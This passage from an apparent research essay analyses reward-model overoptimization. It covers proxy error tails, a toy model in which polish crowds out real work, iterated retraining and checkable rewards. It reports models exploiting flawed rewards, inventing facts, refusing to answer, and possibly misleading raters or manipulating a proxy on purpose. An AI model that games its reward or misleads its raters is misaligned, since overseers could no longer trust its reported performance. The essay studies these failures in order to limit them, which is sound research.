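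One of the researchers expects the result of strong optimization to depend mostly on how good the most overrated outputs are, because error probably has the heavier tail. His reasons are that most everyday measures keep working only because people notice when they stop tracking what matters and correct them, and that systems that exploit a flawed reward often reach very high scores.

Tail measurements give little support for very heavy-tailed error in current reward models, but his point about overrated outputs doesn't depend on it. Every distribution in the table above is light-tailed, and the result still depends on the average quality of the unfamiliar plans. The evidence on that quality is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that much of the identifiable error under one proxy came from formatting, which reduces true value only slightly, and that models never wrote text addressed to the grader.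 But the same training runs produced models that invented facts or refused to answer. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose.

Competition for a limited budget, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, is a reason to expect the most overrated outputs to be bad. Gao and colleagues note that toy versions of this model produce curves very similar to their own.

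The model may also explain why a check on ordinary outputs can be misleading. Suppose a plan's true value is the hours of real work in it, and its score is that value plus 1.5 points for each hour of polish. If writers differ mostly in how much total time they spend, those who work longer do more of both, so error rises with true value. But no writer has more than ten hours. Among plans that use all ten, each hour of real work replaces an hour of polish and lowers the score by half a point. The highest possible score is 15, for ten hours of polish and no real work, while ten hours of real work scores 10. Error and true value are therefore positively associated among ordinary plans, but optimization pushes towards the ten-hour limit, where the association is negative.

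The objection that some improvements require no tradeoff, or help with several things at once, applies mainly before the optimizer reaches that limit. Once it has made all of those improvements, it can increase one feature only by reducing another. It is unclear whether real systems get that close.

### Reasons to expect smaller errors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the outcome can be good if people keep changing which features they reward during optimization. This resembles the common practice of collecting new ratings of the policy's current outputs and retraining the reward model. Kwa allowed that errors might stay smaller than true value if the reward model is as capable as the policy and people keep updating it.

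Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, and each new reward model is as good as the last, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This is k times the score that one round reaches at distance d/k, so the peak is k times as far out and k times as high. With four rounds, the model can move four times as far, or 16 times the KL divergence, before true value declines. True value still eventually declines if people keep optimizing without adding rounds.

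That estimate is probably too favourable. Wang and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which repeated rounds reduced overoptimization, but by less each time. In their own experiments, they sometimes replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward and a penalty for excess error. When they checked 20% of answers instead of 2%, keeping the expected penalty constant, the final model's win rate improved by about 4 percentage points. Yang and colleagues dropped a random half of the criteria at each step, which changed the reward without adding information about true value. On science questions, the fall from the peak shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4.

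Fresh ratings also correct only the errors that raters can see. If a model's outputs mislead the raters, a reward model trained on the new ratings will learn the same mistake, and more rounds of rating will bring it closer to the raters' opinion but not to true value.

Other outputs can be checked directly, for example by running a program's tests. If the check leaves only a small error on every output, the dependence between error and true value hardly matters, because optimization can't lose more than the range of the errors. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that checkable rewards are safer in this way. In three series of public language models, heavy formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common when developers trained on preferences, then stayed flat when they trained on rewards that a computer could verify.

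But the error has to be small on every output that optimization can reach, and a check usually covers only part of what people want. A correct final answer may come with a misleading explanation, and a program that passes its tests may be insecure. Everything the check omits counts as error, and that error can be large on the outputs that pass the check in an unexpected way. Many tasks also have no such check. Yang and colleagues used lists of criteria because questions such as what medical advice to give have no single answer to verify, and those were the settings where they saw true value decline.
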